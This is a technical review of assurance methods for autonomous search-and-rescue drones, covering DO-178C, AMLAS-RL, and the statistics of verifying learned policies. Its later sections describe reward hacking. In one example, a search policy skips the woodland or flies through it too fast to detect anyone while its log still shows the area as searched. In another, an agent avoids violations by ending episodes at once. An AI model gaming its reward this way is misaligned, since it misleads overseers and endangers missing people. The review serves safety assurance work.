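# Assurance of autonomous search and rescue systems: verification, validity, security and human control

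## How autonomous search works and how ordinary safety software is approved

An autonomous search and rescue system is a robot, most often a drone, that chooses where to look for a missing person, travels there and reports what its sensors detect, without a pilot steering it from moment to moment. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use of ground robots to look for victims to 2001, after the collapse of the World Trade Center. Search drones are newer, and many still have pilots. Police Scotland uses at least two people to fly each drone, one to steer and watch the live picture and one to keep the aircraft in sight (Ewers, Anderson and Thomson, 2024, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Critical Wilderness Search And Rescue Using Drones*).

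In engineering, assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system before lives depend on it. Makers of aircraft software settled on a way to produce that evidence decades ago, but their method suits autonomous search drones poorly. Some of a drone's software is produced by training instead of written by a programmer, and a drone that flies safely can still send a search in the wrong direction.

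### From the map to the decision

The search for a walker who has not come down from a hill by dark begins with a probability map, which divides the area into cells and assigns each cell the probability that the walker is there. Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, build one for a flood-prone part of São Paulo, weighting the cells by the last known position, the terrain, satellite images and records of earlier incidents. They use the flying height and the camera's viewing angle to set the cell size, so that one pass covers a cell. For a lost walker, planners can also use statistics on how far people of a similar age and type tend to travel, and Zhou and colleagues name the International Search and Rescue Incident Database as a critical source. For someone who has fallen from a ship, Angelis and Boukas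 (2026), in *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling*, use a drift model that runs on the drone. They report finding the person more than 80% of the time even when the drone starts 20 minutes late. People write most such maps by hand, as formulas or as simulated walkers, though Ewers and colleagues note that machine learning can also produce them.

A planner then turns the map into a route. The one by Dantas and colleagues is hand-written. Its first objective is to choose the visits that maximise

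Z₁ = Σ pⱼyⱼ

within a limit on flying time, where pⱼ is the probability in cell j and yⱼ is the number of times a drone visits it. Its second objective turns this round and minimises the distance flown, provided that the same sum reaches a set floor. Several search heuristics run side by side and share their best routes. When a drone has visited a cell without finding anyone, the planner cuts that cell's probability to near zero and plans again. In simulation, with a correct map, it found 56% of victims, against 49% for a simple rule that always picks the cell offering the most probability per unit of time. Replanning as such brought no measurable gain: a plan fixed at the start did about as well, at 59%.

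A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, produced by training. The one by Ewers and colleagues is a neural network that takes in the map, the drone's position and the path so far at every step, and outputs a heading. Training rewarded it for each bit of probability that the camera newly covered, and penalised it for leaving the area or going over old ground. Each training run took at least 21 days and 500 million simulated steps. Training and testing both took place in a flat simulated square 150 metres on a side. On new random maps, the policy found 19% of simulated people, compared with 12% for a hill-climbing planner and 8% for the "lawnmower" pattern of parallel lines. The shares are low because each flight was only about 500 metres long. The paper's conclusion states that the policy found 160% more people than hill-climbing, but its table gives 1.6 times as many, which is 60%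 more.

Both the written planner and the trained one treat ground as searched once the camera has passed over it. A later learned policy, in *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), makes the same assumption, which is convenient but false. If a cell has a 20% chance of containing the missing person, and a single pass would detect a person there 60% of the time, Bayes' rule leaves about a 9% chance that the person is there after a pass that finds no one. A planner that sets this chance to zero will not send the drone back.

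How much a pass finds depends on the next component, the detector, which marks possible people in the images. It is nearly always trained. Annotators draw boxes round the people in thousands of pictures, and an optimisation routine adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its boxes match theirs closely enough. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the finished detector first proposes a box round each object, then assigns the contents to a class. The paper's example is a car recognising stop signs, but a search detector can make the same errors. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put a real one in the wrong place.

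They also give example numerical requirements for such a component. It should detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Those figures suit a car, which combines many frames before it brakes. With the same 1% limit, a search drone that analysed ten frames a second and sent every detection to its operator could raise a false alarm every ten seconds.

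At present, a police officer or rescuer at a screen judges those alarms, deciding, for example, whether a pale shape under the trees is a jacket or a rock. The planning process around that person is much less tidy than an optimiser. Zhou and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, describe incident commanders who plan and replan in cycles as clues and radio reports come in, and who take a workable option now over the best one later. The same paper reports focus groups with a small sample of eight police officers from five Virginia departments. The researchers worked from notes because confidentiality ruled out recordings. They advise that the people responsible for the search must be able to check whatever a machine proposes.

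The last step is the decision to send rescuers to a spot or to close an area, which means treating it as searched and moving the teams elsewhere. People usually make this decision, but not in every system. *GLIDE* (2025) describes an air-and-ground system that receives its search route from outside, for instance from a user. Once the drones have identified victims, the system carries out the remaining steps automatically. Scouting drones go ahead to check the terrain, and a ground vehicle computes its own route to the victims. The term "autonomous" is therefore more accurate for individual stages of a search than for the whole search.

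### Accidents and wrong information

A search drone can do harm by hitting a rescue helicopter, a member of the ground team or the casualty. Engineers know this kind of harm well. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven case studies of autonomous machines, including a drone for inspecting mines. That drone could fly too close to surfaces, strike equipment or, at worst, start a fire or an explosion. To address these hazards, it has a function that makes it retrace its path and land when something fails.

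The other kind of harm comes from wrong information. The detector may miss a person in view, a team may close an area while the missing person is still in it, or a false alarm may send rescuers up the wrong gully at night. A fire-fighting drone, another case in Farrell and colleagues' collection, could cause both kinds of harm, since its listed hazards include unsafe navigation and mistaking where the fire is.

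Wrong information can be worse than none. Dantas and colleagues gave their planner maps of varying quality and measured the share of simulated victims it found. The planner found 52% with an exact map and 38% with no map, when it weighted every cell equally. With heavy random noise in the map, it still found 41%. With a strong systematic bias, meaning a consistent error in one direction, it found only 20%, about half as many as with no map. Failing to detect a person plausibly misleads a search in the same way, though the simulation did not test this. When the planner rules out the cell she is in, the probability shifts to cells where she is not, and later flights search those instead.

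A collision leaves wreckage, but a missed person leaves the same record as a good search over empty ground, and nobody may discover the error for weeks, if ever. Reducing one harm can also increase the other. Landing at the first sign of trouble is sound practice for a mine-inspection drone, and it protects people near a search drone too, but it also stops the search. Flying lower makes a person larger in the image but brings the rotors closer to the trees. Evidence that a drone flies safely is therefore very little help in deciding whether to trust its reports that nobody is there.

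### Four questions about a system that acts by itself

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can fail its users into four research areas, each with a plain question or aim: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" For a search drone, this could mean showing that the software always turns the drone for home while the battery holds enough charge for the trip. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In the battery example, φ might include a limit on headwind speed. If the wind exceeds that limit, the proof is still correct but no longer applies, and the drone may run out of charge before it gets home.

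The other way a verified system can disappoint is that ψ was the wrong requirement. This is the question of validity, "Did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. The robot tips out its container and cleans up the same dirt again, indefinitely.

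Dantas and colleagues describe a search planner that met its objective but found few victims. Under their second objective, the planner minimises travel as long as each plan collects a minimum amount of probability. With that minimum set low, at 0.1, a single drone met its target by the shortest route, finished the plan almost at once and needed another. It went through 64 replans and 126 observations, circling easy ground, and found under 5% of the victims, although no line of the code was faulty. Under the first objective, the same drone on the same small test map found about 80% with 36 observations. Russell and colleagues remark that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

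Security concerns deliberate interference by people with no authority over the system. An attacker could broadcast false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing) so that the drone photographs one valley but logs the coordinates of the next. The log would then show a thorough search of a valley the drone had not photographed.

Control, the last of the four topics, concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For example, when a helicopter arrives to winch up a casualty, the supervisor needs the drone out of that airspace at once, whatever its route plan contains. Engineers distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each action, from a human on the loop, who can intervene while supervising a system that acts by itself. Most designs for autonomous search aim for a human on the loop, but experiments are needed to test whether one supervisor can intervene in time and with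 an accurate picture of events.

### How airborne software earns approval

Conventional aviation software has a very thorough answer to the first of these questions. The usual route to approval is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in December 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, where it is called ED-12C. Its first version dates from 1982. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, is based on the same text. DO-178C sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that shows they have been met.

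Before this process starts, a separate safety assessment determines how serious a failure of the software could be. The resulting scale runs from level A, for failures that could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, to level E, for failures with no effect on safety (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, 2017). Each higher level keeps the objectives of the one below and adds more. *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), describes what each level adds.

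| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | No objectives |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements that match the system's requirements; a finished program that meets them |
| C | Major | Low-level requirements; tests that run every statement in the code |
| B | Hazardous | Independent checks on many objectives; tests that take every decision both ways |
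| A | Catastrophic | More independence; the strictest analysis of test coverage |

The battery function, for example, might be assigned level C. The system requirement is that the drone reaches its launch point with 15% of its charge left. A high-level software requirement derived from this is to use distance and wind to recompute, every second, the energy needed to return. Low-level requirements specify the formula, the units, the rounding and what happens when the wind estimate is lost. A programmer writes code to meet these requirements, and testers base their tests on the requirements, not on the code.

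Engineers trace these links in both directions. Each requirement must lead to code and to a test, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) stresses in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement above it counts against the applicant even when it works.

Structural coverage finds problems that tracing on paper misses. Testers run all the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code executed. If some part never ran, either a requirement is missing or the program contains behaviour that nobody asked for, as an engineer from the certification firm Verocel explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. In the battery function, the unexecuted lines might be an old demonstration mode that switches the return off. Coverage also gives testers an agreed point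 at which to stop. When somebody later changes the code, the FAA circular calls for an impact analysis, which identifies what changed, what the change affects, and which checks to repeat.

Holloway and Graydon set out to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and two of their findings matter for search drones. The first is that DO-178C only secures correctness, meaning that the program does what its requirements state. For safety, it relies on a separate process to put everything that safety needs into the requirements and to choose the right software level. If that process errs, developers will correctly implement a bad requirement.

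The DO-178C level scale measures failure conditions for the aircraft, and a detector that misses a casualty does not endanger the aircraft. Read literally, the scale would put that failure at or near level E and require almost no evidence about it. A team could therefore follow DO-178C scrupulously and spend nearly all its effort on preventing aircraft accidents rather than missed casualties.

They also found that, for most objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why meeting them is enough. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C largely agreed that the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes sharply, about why. Aviation's confidence in the method therefore rests more on long use than on a written justification. This is tolerable while software stays of the same kind, but it becomes awkward when engineers want to replace an objective that no longer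 fits, because they cannot look up what it was meant to achieve.

### What a trained network changes

The method depends on premises that engineers seldom state because they hold so reliably for ordinary code. Engineers assume that people can specify the behaviour they want in enough detail to build from, that every line of code has a purpose somebody can trace, and that an engineer can find and repair a fault without changing the rest of the software.

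The first premise holds only in part for a trained detector. People can still specify results, such as a share of frames or a distance in metres, but nobody knows how to write low-level requirements for what a person looks like from 60 metres up, half under a pine tree, in a grey coat. Paterson and colleagues explain that developers instead replace the detailed specification with a data set that is meant to represent it. Any gap in that data is then a gap in the specification. If the training images contain no one lying in snow, that requirement is missing, and no document records its absence.

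The second premise fails because a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of them, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Tracing from the data and network design to the finished weights is also difficult, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) attributes to scale, opacity and the randomness of training. Structural coverage loses its meaning too. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of an empty field can execute all of the code, giving testers full coverage without showing whether the detector finds people.

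Zietsman's paper, which also promotes Zietsman's own framework, attributes the breakdown to AI systems being non-deterministic. It quotes a report on the subject from the European regulator: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The quotation is right, but non-determinism doesn't quite explain the problem here. Language models often choose their output partly at random, but a detector with fixed weights generally does not, and will miss the same person in the same image every time. The statistical part is how the requirement shaped those weights.

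Repairs to a trained detector are also hard to isolate. Suppose a review shows that the detector misses people in orange jackets against autumn bracken. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the team collects more pictures of orange jackets and retrains the detector. This changes weights throughout the network, and the new version may miss people whom the old one found. An impact analysis identifies which parts of a system a change could affect, but retraining leaves no obvious way to separate those parts from the rest, so the cautious course is to repeat all the tests.

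The ordinary method can still be applied to the rest of the drone, including the autopilot, the battery logic and a hand-written planner. But a program can satisfy that method and still fail a search. The planner that found under 5% of victims, for example, consisted entirely of traceable code. Writing software by hand makes it easier to verify, but establishing its validity remains about as hard.

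Engineers can partly replace the assurance that is lost when software is trained rather than written by hand. They can prove properties of a network mathematically, add a runtime monitor (a simpler component that watches the network in flight and overrides it near a limit), or design the system so that the network's errors can do little damage. A review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that each of these methods covers only some certification objectives, and that none is enough by itself at every level of criticality. An applicant therefore has to combine them, add evidence about data, training and testing (which European regulators call learning assurance), and explain why the combination is sufficient.

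The first is the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. It corresponds to φ in Russell and colleagues' formula. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is, with three or four grades of each. Even this short list yields 1,728 combinations. For a search drone, the list would also need to cover height above ground, tree cover, snow and radio link quality. Paterson and colleagues concede that showing such a list to be complete is still a research problem. In practice, searches also tend to happen in bad weather and poor light, near the edge of any domain that a developer could test cheaply.

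The second idea is the safety case. Holloway and Graydon quote a common definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. They sensibly leave out the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from the original, because a bad safety case is still a safety case. A safety case has a top claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for those claims, and a list of the assumptions and conditions under which the argument holds. DO-178C sets the same objectives for every applicant without stating the reasoning behind them, whereas an applicant who writes a safety case must state the reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge it. Paterson and colleagues offer a method for building a safety case alongside a trained component, in six stages that cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

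For the walker on the hill, such a case might include the claim that in daylight, below 60 metres and over open ground, the detector marks at least nine in ten people who are in view. Test flights over volunteers could support this claim. It would no longer hold at dusk or over forest, and the case would have to show that the operator finds out when this happens. The case would also need a claim about what a commander may conclude when the drone reports nobody, which has seldom been needed for aircraft software.

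## A navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning and its safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method developed by Paterson and colleagues. The original version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), is mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. Supervised learning suits a detector but not a policy that steers a robot, because nobody can label the correct heading for every position the robot might be in. Developers usually train such a policy by reinforcement learning, which is organised trial and error.

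At each time step the policy receives a state (for a drone, perhaps its position, battery charge and sensor readings) and outputs an action, such as a change of heading. A simulator works out what happens next and returns a new state together with a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An assessor then has no data set to inspect. The policy's own actions determine which states it meets, so a policy that learns early to keep out of narrow gullies gets little practice in them.

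Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (July 2025) and named the result AMLAS-RL. Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle, not a search robot. The vehicle sets the speed of its left and right wheels and has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. Staying in any of eight unsafe zones might damage the cargo, and hitting the one obstacle ends the mission. The simulator places everything at random for each mission.

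The method can also be applied to search because none of its six stages depends on the cargo. A search drone also has a limited battery, obstacles to avoid and places where it should not linger, and its policy may also be learned rather than programmed. Paterson and colleagues mention an AMLAS safety case for a related application, a wildfire alert system, centred on the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one.

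The example is easier than a search in one important way, because sixteen of the vehicle's range sensors detect the goal and anyone watching the simulation can see whether the vehicle reached it. A drone has no sensor that points to the missing person, so testers can count a miss only if they already know where the person is.

### Six stages for one small vehicle

Stage 1, safety scoping, sets requirements for the vehicle that don't depend on how it is built. Imrie and colleagues used a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers apply guidewords such as LATE or MORE to a design and ask what each deviation would cause. The study indicated that spending a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones during a mission would put the cargo at substantial risk. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal with energy left, spend no more than 20 time steps in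 unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.

The 0.6 figure comes from "domain knowledge", with no derivation. AMLAS permits this because it takes the system's safety requirements as given. In Hawkins and colleagues' approach, the safety case records this as an explicit assumption, and the evidence for it belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A reviewer should therefore check that the whole-system safety case addresses the validity of the 0.6.

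Stage 2 translates these requirements into requirements for the learned component. This takes work for a detector. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, "identify pedestrians" becomes a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian a bounding box may be. The navigation policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's, and Imrie and colleagues leave them unchanged. They do mark collisions and time in unsafe zones as violations that conflict with reaching the goal, so that the engineers who design the reward know what the trade-offs are.

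AMLAS-RL differs most from the original AMLAS in Stage 3, where it produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies these requirements to the simulator and to how training explores it. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. In this example, the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, represents the vehicle perfectly because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. A drone's developers would have to justify their simulated wind, trees and camera images separately, and Imrie and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and a physical robot to a later demonstrator.

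In stage 4 the developers train the policy, a neural network that takes in 48 range readings and outputs two wheel speeds. The reward at each step is

R = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) − c

where D is the distance to the goal, β is a scaling factor, and c is a cost of 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. One feature of this design is good. If β is constant, the progress terms add up over a mission to β times the distance gained, so apart from the effect of discounting the vehicle earns nothing by driving back and forth, unlike the robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dirt to clean it up again. But the cost of time in unsafe zones is the same for the twenty-first step as for the first. Nothing in the reward corresponds to the limit of 20, and a hundred unsafe steps cost as much as one collision.

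In Stage 5, verification, the independent team ran 500 missions with random layouts, then 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The 250 targeted missions follow the advice of Paterson and colleagues that verification data should over-represent realistic cases likely to cause trouble. The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from another 5,000 missions and analysed it by model checking.

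| | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 missions) | Independent test (500) | Started near obstacle (250) | Model checking (model from 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The policy therefore never reaches stage 6, deployment, in which engineers would test it inside the complete system, log sequences of faulty behaviour, and possibly add an override that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one.

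The table also implies that roughly 32% of missions in the developers' test ended with the vehicle out of energy, which the paper does not discuss. A test mission can end only at the goal, in a collision or with no energy left, and 60.2% ended at the goal and about 7.6% in a collision. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the original 250 units of energy, so a little more energy probably would not have saved most of the stranded vehicles. This may be tolerable for a delivery cart, but a drone that runs out of energy falls, so a requirement that allows 40% of missions to fail in any way could not be applied to a search without changes.

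### How much 60.2% proves

The developers accepted the policy because 60.2% is more than 60%. But 60.2% is only the share of successes in one random sample of missions. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is approximately

0.602 ± 1.96 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000)

or about 57% to 63%. The data are compatible with a policy that meets the requirement and with one that misses it by three percentage points. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would still score 60% or more in about a quarter of such tests.

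The independent test has half as many missions as the other test, so its interval is wider, at about 57% to 65%. Pooling the two tests gives a success rate of 60.4% over 1,500 missions, with a lower limit of about 58%. Neither the independent test nor the pooled result demonstrates the required success rate of at least 0.6, but both are consistent with it.

The number of missions needed to demonstrate it is roughly

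n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the observed success rate, d is its distance from the requirement, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. With p at 0.602 and d at 0.002, n comes to about 160,000. A simulator could run that many, but at ten real flights a day it would take more than forty years. If the policy had instead scored 65%, about 250 missions would have been enough. The practical lesson is to aim for a policy that clears its requirement comfortably, because the cost of proof grows with the inverse square of the margin.

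The collision rate over 1,000 missions was 7.56%, with an interval from about 6% to 9%, which is entirely below the required limit of 10%. (Oddly, 7.56% of 1,000 missions is not a whole number of collisions.) In the 250 missions that started near the obstacle, the rate was almost the same, but the interval extends to nearly 12%, so the evidence is not enough to show that the policy meets the requirement there.

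The same arithmetic weakens part of the case against the policy. It succeeded in 144 of 250 missions (57.6%), six short of the 150 needed to pass, and the confidence interval runs from about 51% to 64%. Chance could easily account for that shortfall. It is also somewhat unclear whether the 60% requirement applies to the harder missions on their own, since a policy that succeeds in exactly 60% of all missions must fall below 60% in the harder ones. If the vehicle has to achieve 60% from every kind of start, stage 1 should have required that explicitly. The decision to send the policy back still seems right, because developers carry the burden of proof and the near-obstacle results for time in unsafe zones are worse.

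In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter acceptance test for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. The buyer accepts a policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is below the permitted rate. This bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a small chance, such as 5%, of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. The vehicle failed 398 of 1,000 missions, which gives a bound of about 42%. The permitted rate was 40%, so the test would reject a policy that the developers had passed.

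They also count a mission as a failure if it misses its objective or exceeds its safety limit. With separate averages, a policy can score well on each measure without meeting every requirement in the same mission. For example, a vehicle that reached the goal after 40 steps in unsafe zones counts towards the 60.2% in the table. The proportion of missions that met all the requirements can't be higher than 60.2%, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

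### An average cannot verify a limit

The requirement limits the steps each mission may spend in unsafe zones, but the tests report a mean over missions. If three quarters of the missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the mean would be 15.75, slightly below the developers' 15.94, even though most missions had broken the limit. Real missions are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the mean does not rule it out.

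A mean above the limit is more informative. The near-obstacle missions averaged 23.48 steps, so some of them must have exceeded 20. Some missions in the general tests probably did too. The developers could have counted and reported the missions that went over 20 steps, using the records they already kept. They would also have needed to decide how many such missions are acceptable, because the requirement as written allows none, and no finite number of trials can prove that a random process will never exceed the limit.

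Averages can also mislead in a search. An average detection rate of 80% across a hillside could combine 95% on open grass with 35% in the trees, and a commander who stopped searching the wood because of the average would be overestimating the chance of having detected someone there.

### Model checking with the labels reversed

Model checking computes the probability of an outcome in a mathematical model of the system, whereas testing runs the policy and counts outcomes. Imrie and colleagues describe each moment of a mission by the status of the journey, the energy left, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to an unsafe zone. They use 5,000 runs to estimate the probability of moving from each combination of these four quantities to the next. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The model checker PRISM can then compute how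 likely the chain is to end at the goal.

The computation is exact for the chain, but the chain is estimated from 5,000 runs and therefore has sampling error. Even a direct count of 60.4% successes in 5,000 missions would have an interval reaching down to 59%. The chain also omits information such as the direction of travel and, until the vehicle arrives, the distance to the goal, so two situations that the model treats as the same state may have very different chances of success. The close agreement between model and tests is reassuring, but both use the same policy in the same simulator.

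Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a formal abstraction of how the controller executes in settings with faults or noisy sensors, and refine it step by step. The resulting guarantees come from analysing the controller rather than sampling its trips, but they still depend on a correct description of the environment.

There is a more basic problem in the formulas that Imrie and colleagues printed. They number the status of the journey m, where 2 means that the vehicle has collided and 3 means that it has reached the goal. The properties for PRISM to check then read

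P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 and P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

With those labels, the vehicle must collide in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. A vehicle that always drove into the obstacle would meet both requirements. In the reported results, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.4% of missions and collided in 5.8%. These figures fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the files PRISM processed.

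The reward function has a similar mistake. The printed formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, −0.1 and −10, so each collision would add 10 points to the vehicle's reward. The code presumably has the right sign, since successes rose much faster than collisions during training. The formula given earlier in this report is corrected.

These are small errors in an illustrative paper. In a real safety case they would matter more, because a reviewer who has only the document cannot tell which version the engineers ran. PRISM would also have accepted the reversed formulas and returned a mathematically correct answer. A proof establishes that a model satisfies a formula, but somebody has to check that the formula expresses the requirement. For the AMLAS safety case, Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the formal properties represent the intent of the requirement, and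 a separate claim that the formal model represents the component and its surroundings. An easy precaution is to run the check on an obviously bad policy, such as one that always crashes, and confirm that the policy fails.

The third printed property computes the expected time in unsafe zones, so the model checking repeats the mistake of using a mean to verify a limit. A better model would count unsafe steps, so that the checker could compute the probability that the count exceeds 20.

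### What a clean record is worth

Failures of the most serious kind should be rare enough that a test finds none. A short calculation gives the meaning of such a record. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no failures in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Researchers on drug safety use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

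A claim of less than one collision in 100 flights needs 300 flights without a collision, and a claim of less than one in 10,000 needs 30,000. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials put the success rate above only 83.2%, using the slightly stricter two-sided convention. A single failure in n flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Retraining produces a different policy, so it in effect resets n to zero.

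*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for an effect before relying on a count of zero. The same advice applies to search. If a drone makes 60 passes over hidden volunteers and reports every one, the rule of three bounds its miss rate at about 5% for volunteers hidden in that way. Sixty real searches in which nobody later found a body in a closed area do not support such a bound, because many misses would never be discovered.

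The calculation also needs independent trials. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, and GS and colleagues require a new random start and random noise for every run. *Physical AI* warns that trials with physical robots may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. Fifty passes over the same volunteers on one hillside, in the same afternoon light, provide much less information than fifty passes on different days.

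Better statistical design can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. It describes a sequential test that cuts this number by up to 32% by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to graded scores, which carry more information per trial than pass or fail. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to narrow the confidence interval. These methods make it possible to compare two policies with much less testing, but cutting 160,000 flights by a third would still leave more than 100,000, which is impractical.

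### A search policy that avoids the wood

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which the reward does not penalise but which might endanger the cargo. Statistical tests measure how often a policy meets the testers' criterion for success, so they are poor at detecting reward hacking if training rewarded the same criterion.

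A drone rewarded for the area it covers per minute can learn to search the wrong place first. For example, it might cover 4 hectares a minute over open moor but only 1 in a wood, where it must fly slowly to see between the trees. The missing walker probably went into the wood for shelter, so the map gives each hectare of wood ten times the probability of a hectare of moor. The detector would find 90% of people on the moor and, at the slow speed, 50% of people in the wood. In units of the probability that the walker is in one hectare of moor, the chance of finding them in a minute's search is 4 × 1 × 0.9 = 3.6 on the moor and 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5 in the wood. Searching the wood is better but earns only a quarter of the reward, so a well-trained policy will sweep the moor and leave the wood for last, and its record will still show a large area searched.

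An obvious fix is to reward newly covered probability instead of area, as Ewers, Anderson and Thomson did in *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2025). That would send the drone to the wood, but their reward has no term for trees, light or speed. If the policy could choose its speed, it would earn the most by crossing the wood at the full 4 hectares a minute, which would bring four times the reward of a slow search. If the detector found only 10% of people at that speed, the value of each minute would fall from 5 to 4, and the log would still show the wood as searched.

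The policy that Ewers and colleagues trained cannot exploit this weakness, because their simulated drone always moves in equal steps at a fixed height. The weakness would appear if somebody used the same reward in a more realistic simulator, which Ewers and colleagues (2024) recommend as future work. The reward should then multiply the probability that a person is at each location by the chance of detecting them there, given the speed, height and vegetation. Experiments are needed to test how well the predicted chance of detection holds in the field.

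An agent can also game a safety measure. GS and colleagues point out that it can avoid all safety violations by ending each episode immediately. In a search, a drone could similarly avoid collisions by returning to base at the first gust of wind. Their combined measure accounts for this by counting any flight that does not complete its task as a failure.

AMLAS-RL has no special technique for finding reward hacking, but its verification team rightly tests outcomes chosen independently of the reward. For a search drone, the team might place simulated casualties in each type of terrain and report the proportion found in each. A policy that avoids woodland would score zero there, however high its total reward. Imrie and colleagues add that finding reward hacking may reveal a gap in the safety requirements, in which case changing the reward alone is not enough.

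### Covering situations and planting faults

Random testing covers common situations often and unusual ones rarely, and targeted testing depends on somebody thinking of the right situations to test. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) try to choose tests more systematically for a drone that surveys a mine. They list the features that define a situation and record which combinations the tests have covered. This situation coverage serves a similar purpose to structural coverage in ordinary software, but it counts situations instead of lines of code.

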